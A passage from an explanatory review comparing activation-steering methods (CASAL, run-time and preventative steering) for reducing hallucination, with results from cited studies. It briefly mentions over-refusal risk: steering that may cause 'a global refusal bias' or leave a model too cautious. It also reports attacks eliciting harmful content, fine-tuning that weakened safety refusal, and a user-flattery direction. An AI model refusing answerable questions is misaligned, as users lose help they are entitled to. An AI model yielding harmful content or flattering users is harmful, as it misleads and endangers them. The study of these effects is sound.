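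The two methods also use different information. CASAL learns to push known questions away from abstention, while the other method pushes known and unknown questions alike toward it. Hasanov and colleagues warn that such uniform steering may introduce "a global refusal bias". Yang and colleagues didn't test the natural comparisons for CASAL, which would be gated steering with a detector trained on the same labels, or a version that reverses the push when the detector classifies a question as known.

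Even applying the same vector to every question doesn't have to do this much damage. Sadeghi and Becker's mean-difference vector raised abstention on correct answers by only 1 to 7 points. They used different questions and models from Yang and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the damage at layer 30 came from the choice of layer and strength.

Run-time steering still has the practical advantage that a developer can change its strength from one question to the next, for example to make a model more cautious about medicine than about films. With CASAL, the strength is fixed when training ends, so changing the coverage requires another round of training.

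### Steering during fine-tuning on new facts

Preventative steering also combines steering with training, but for nearly the opposite purpose. It is meant to keep fine-tuning done for some other reason from making a model hallucinate more.

Learning new facts carries that risk, as the tests of SEAT showed. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't. Accuracy on other known facts first reached 93%, then fell about 15 points as the model learned the unfamiliar ones. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed level, so the unfamiliar facts caused the drop. The researchers who proposed preventative steering suspect that such training also makes a model more willing to state things it isn't sure of, because a true but unfamiliar fact looks much like an invented one.

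Their remedy is to add a "hallucination" direction to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a tendency $T$ to state unfamiliar things, and that the added vector supplies $c$ of it. The weights then need to supply only $w = T - c$, which is all that remains once the vector is removed. With run-time steering, training builds the full $T$ into the weights, and the steering subtracts $c$ whenever the model runs. Both methods end at $T - c$, but run-time steering also disturbs anything else the vector affects, possibly including recall of the new facts.

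CASAL steers the model toward the behaviour the developer wants and trains the weights to reproduce the effect. Preventative steering instead applies a push toward unwanted behaviour, so that training is less likely to build that behaviour into the weights. It doesn't use labels for known and unknown questions or teach the model which questions to decline.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each rewritten as 20 short conversations. They steered in all layers. A judge model scored hallucination from 0 to 100 on 20 separate questions, with ten replies to each. The table compares the two kinds of steering at the strengths that brought this score back to about 20, its level before fine-tuning.

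| | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering at run time | 37% |
| Steering during fine-tuning | 79% |

Preventative steering reduced accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, compared with 56 for run-time steering. Run-time steering also substantially reduced accuracy on MMLU, while preventative steering largely preserved it. Steering during training clearly worked better, at least for one model and one set of facts.

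When the researchers used preventative steering on ordinary medical data that doesn't encourage hallucination, the hallucination score fell to nearly zero, below where it started. This may be an added benefit, or the model may have become too cautious. They checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that gives little evidence of whether a model declines open-ended questions it could answer.

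Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) had less success in a later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data chosen to induce hallucination and steered in only one layer. Even at the highest steering strength, the hallucination score stayed at 77% for Qwen2.5-7B, 95% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70% for Qwen2.5-14B. The difference in layers could explain the weaker effect, but so could the hallucination-inducing data.

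Steering changed safety refusal far more than hallucination. The share of attacks that drew harmful content from the models fell from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. As Tang and colleagues point out, the fine-tuning data seem to have weakened safety refusal, so the steering may mostly have prevented that damage. A second direction, for flattering the user, had smaller, mixed effects. On Llama, it raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 8% to 12%. MMLU scores and the coherence of the replies hardly changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change in safety.
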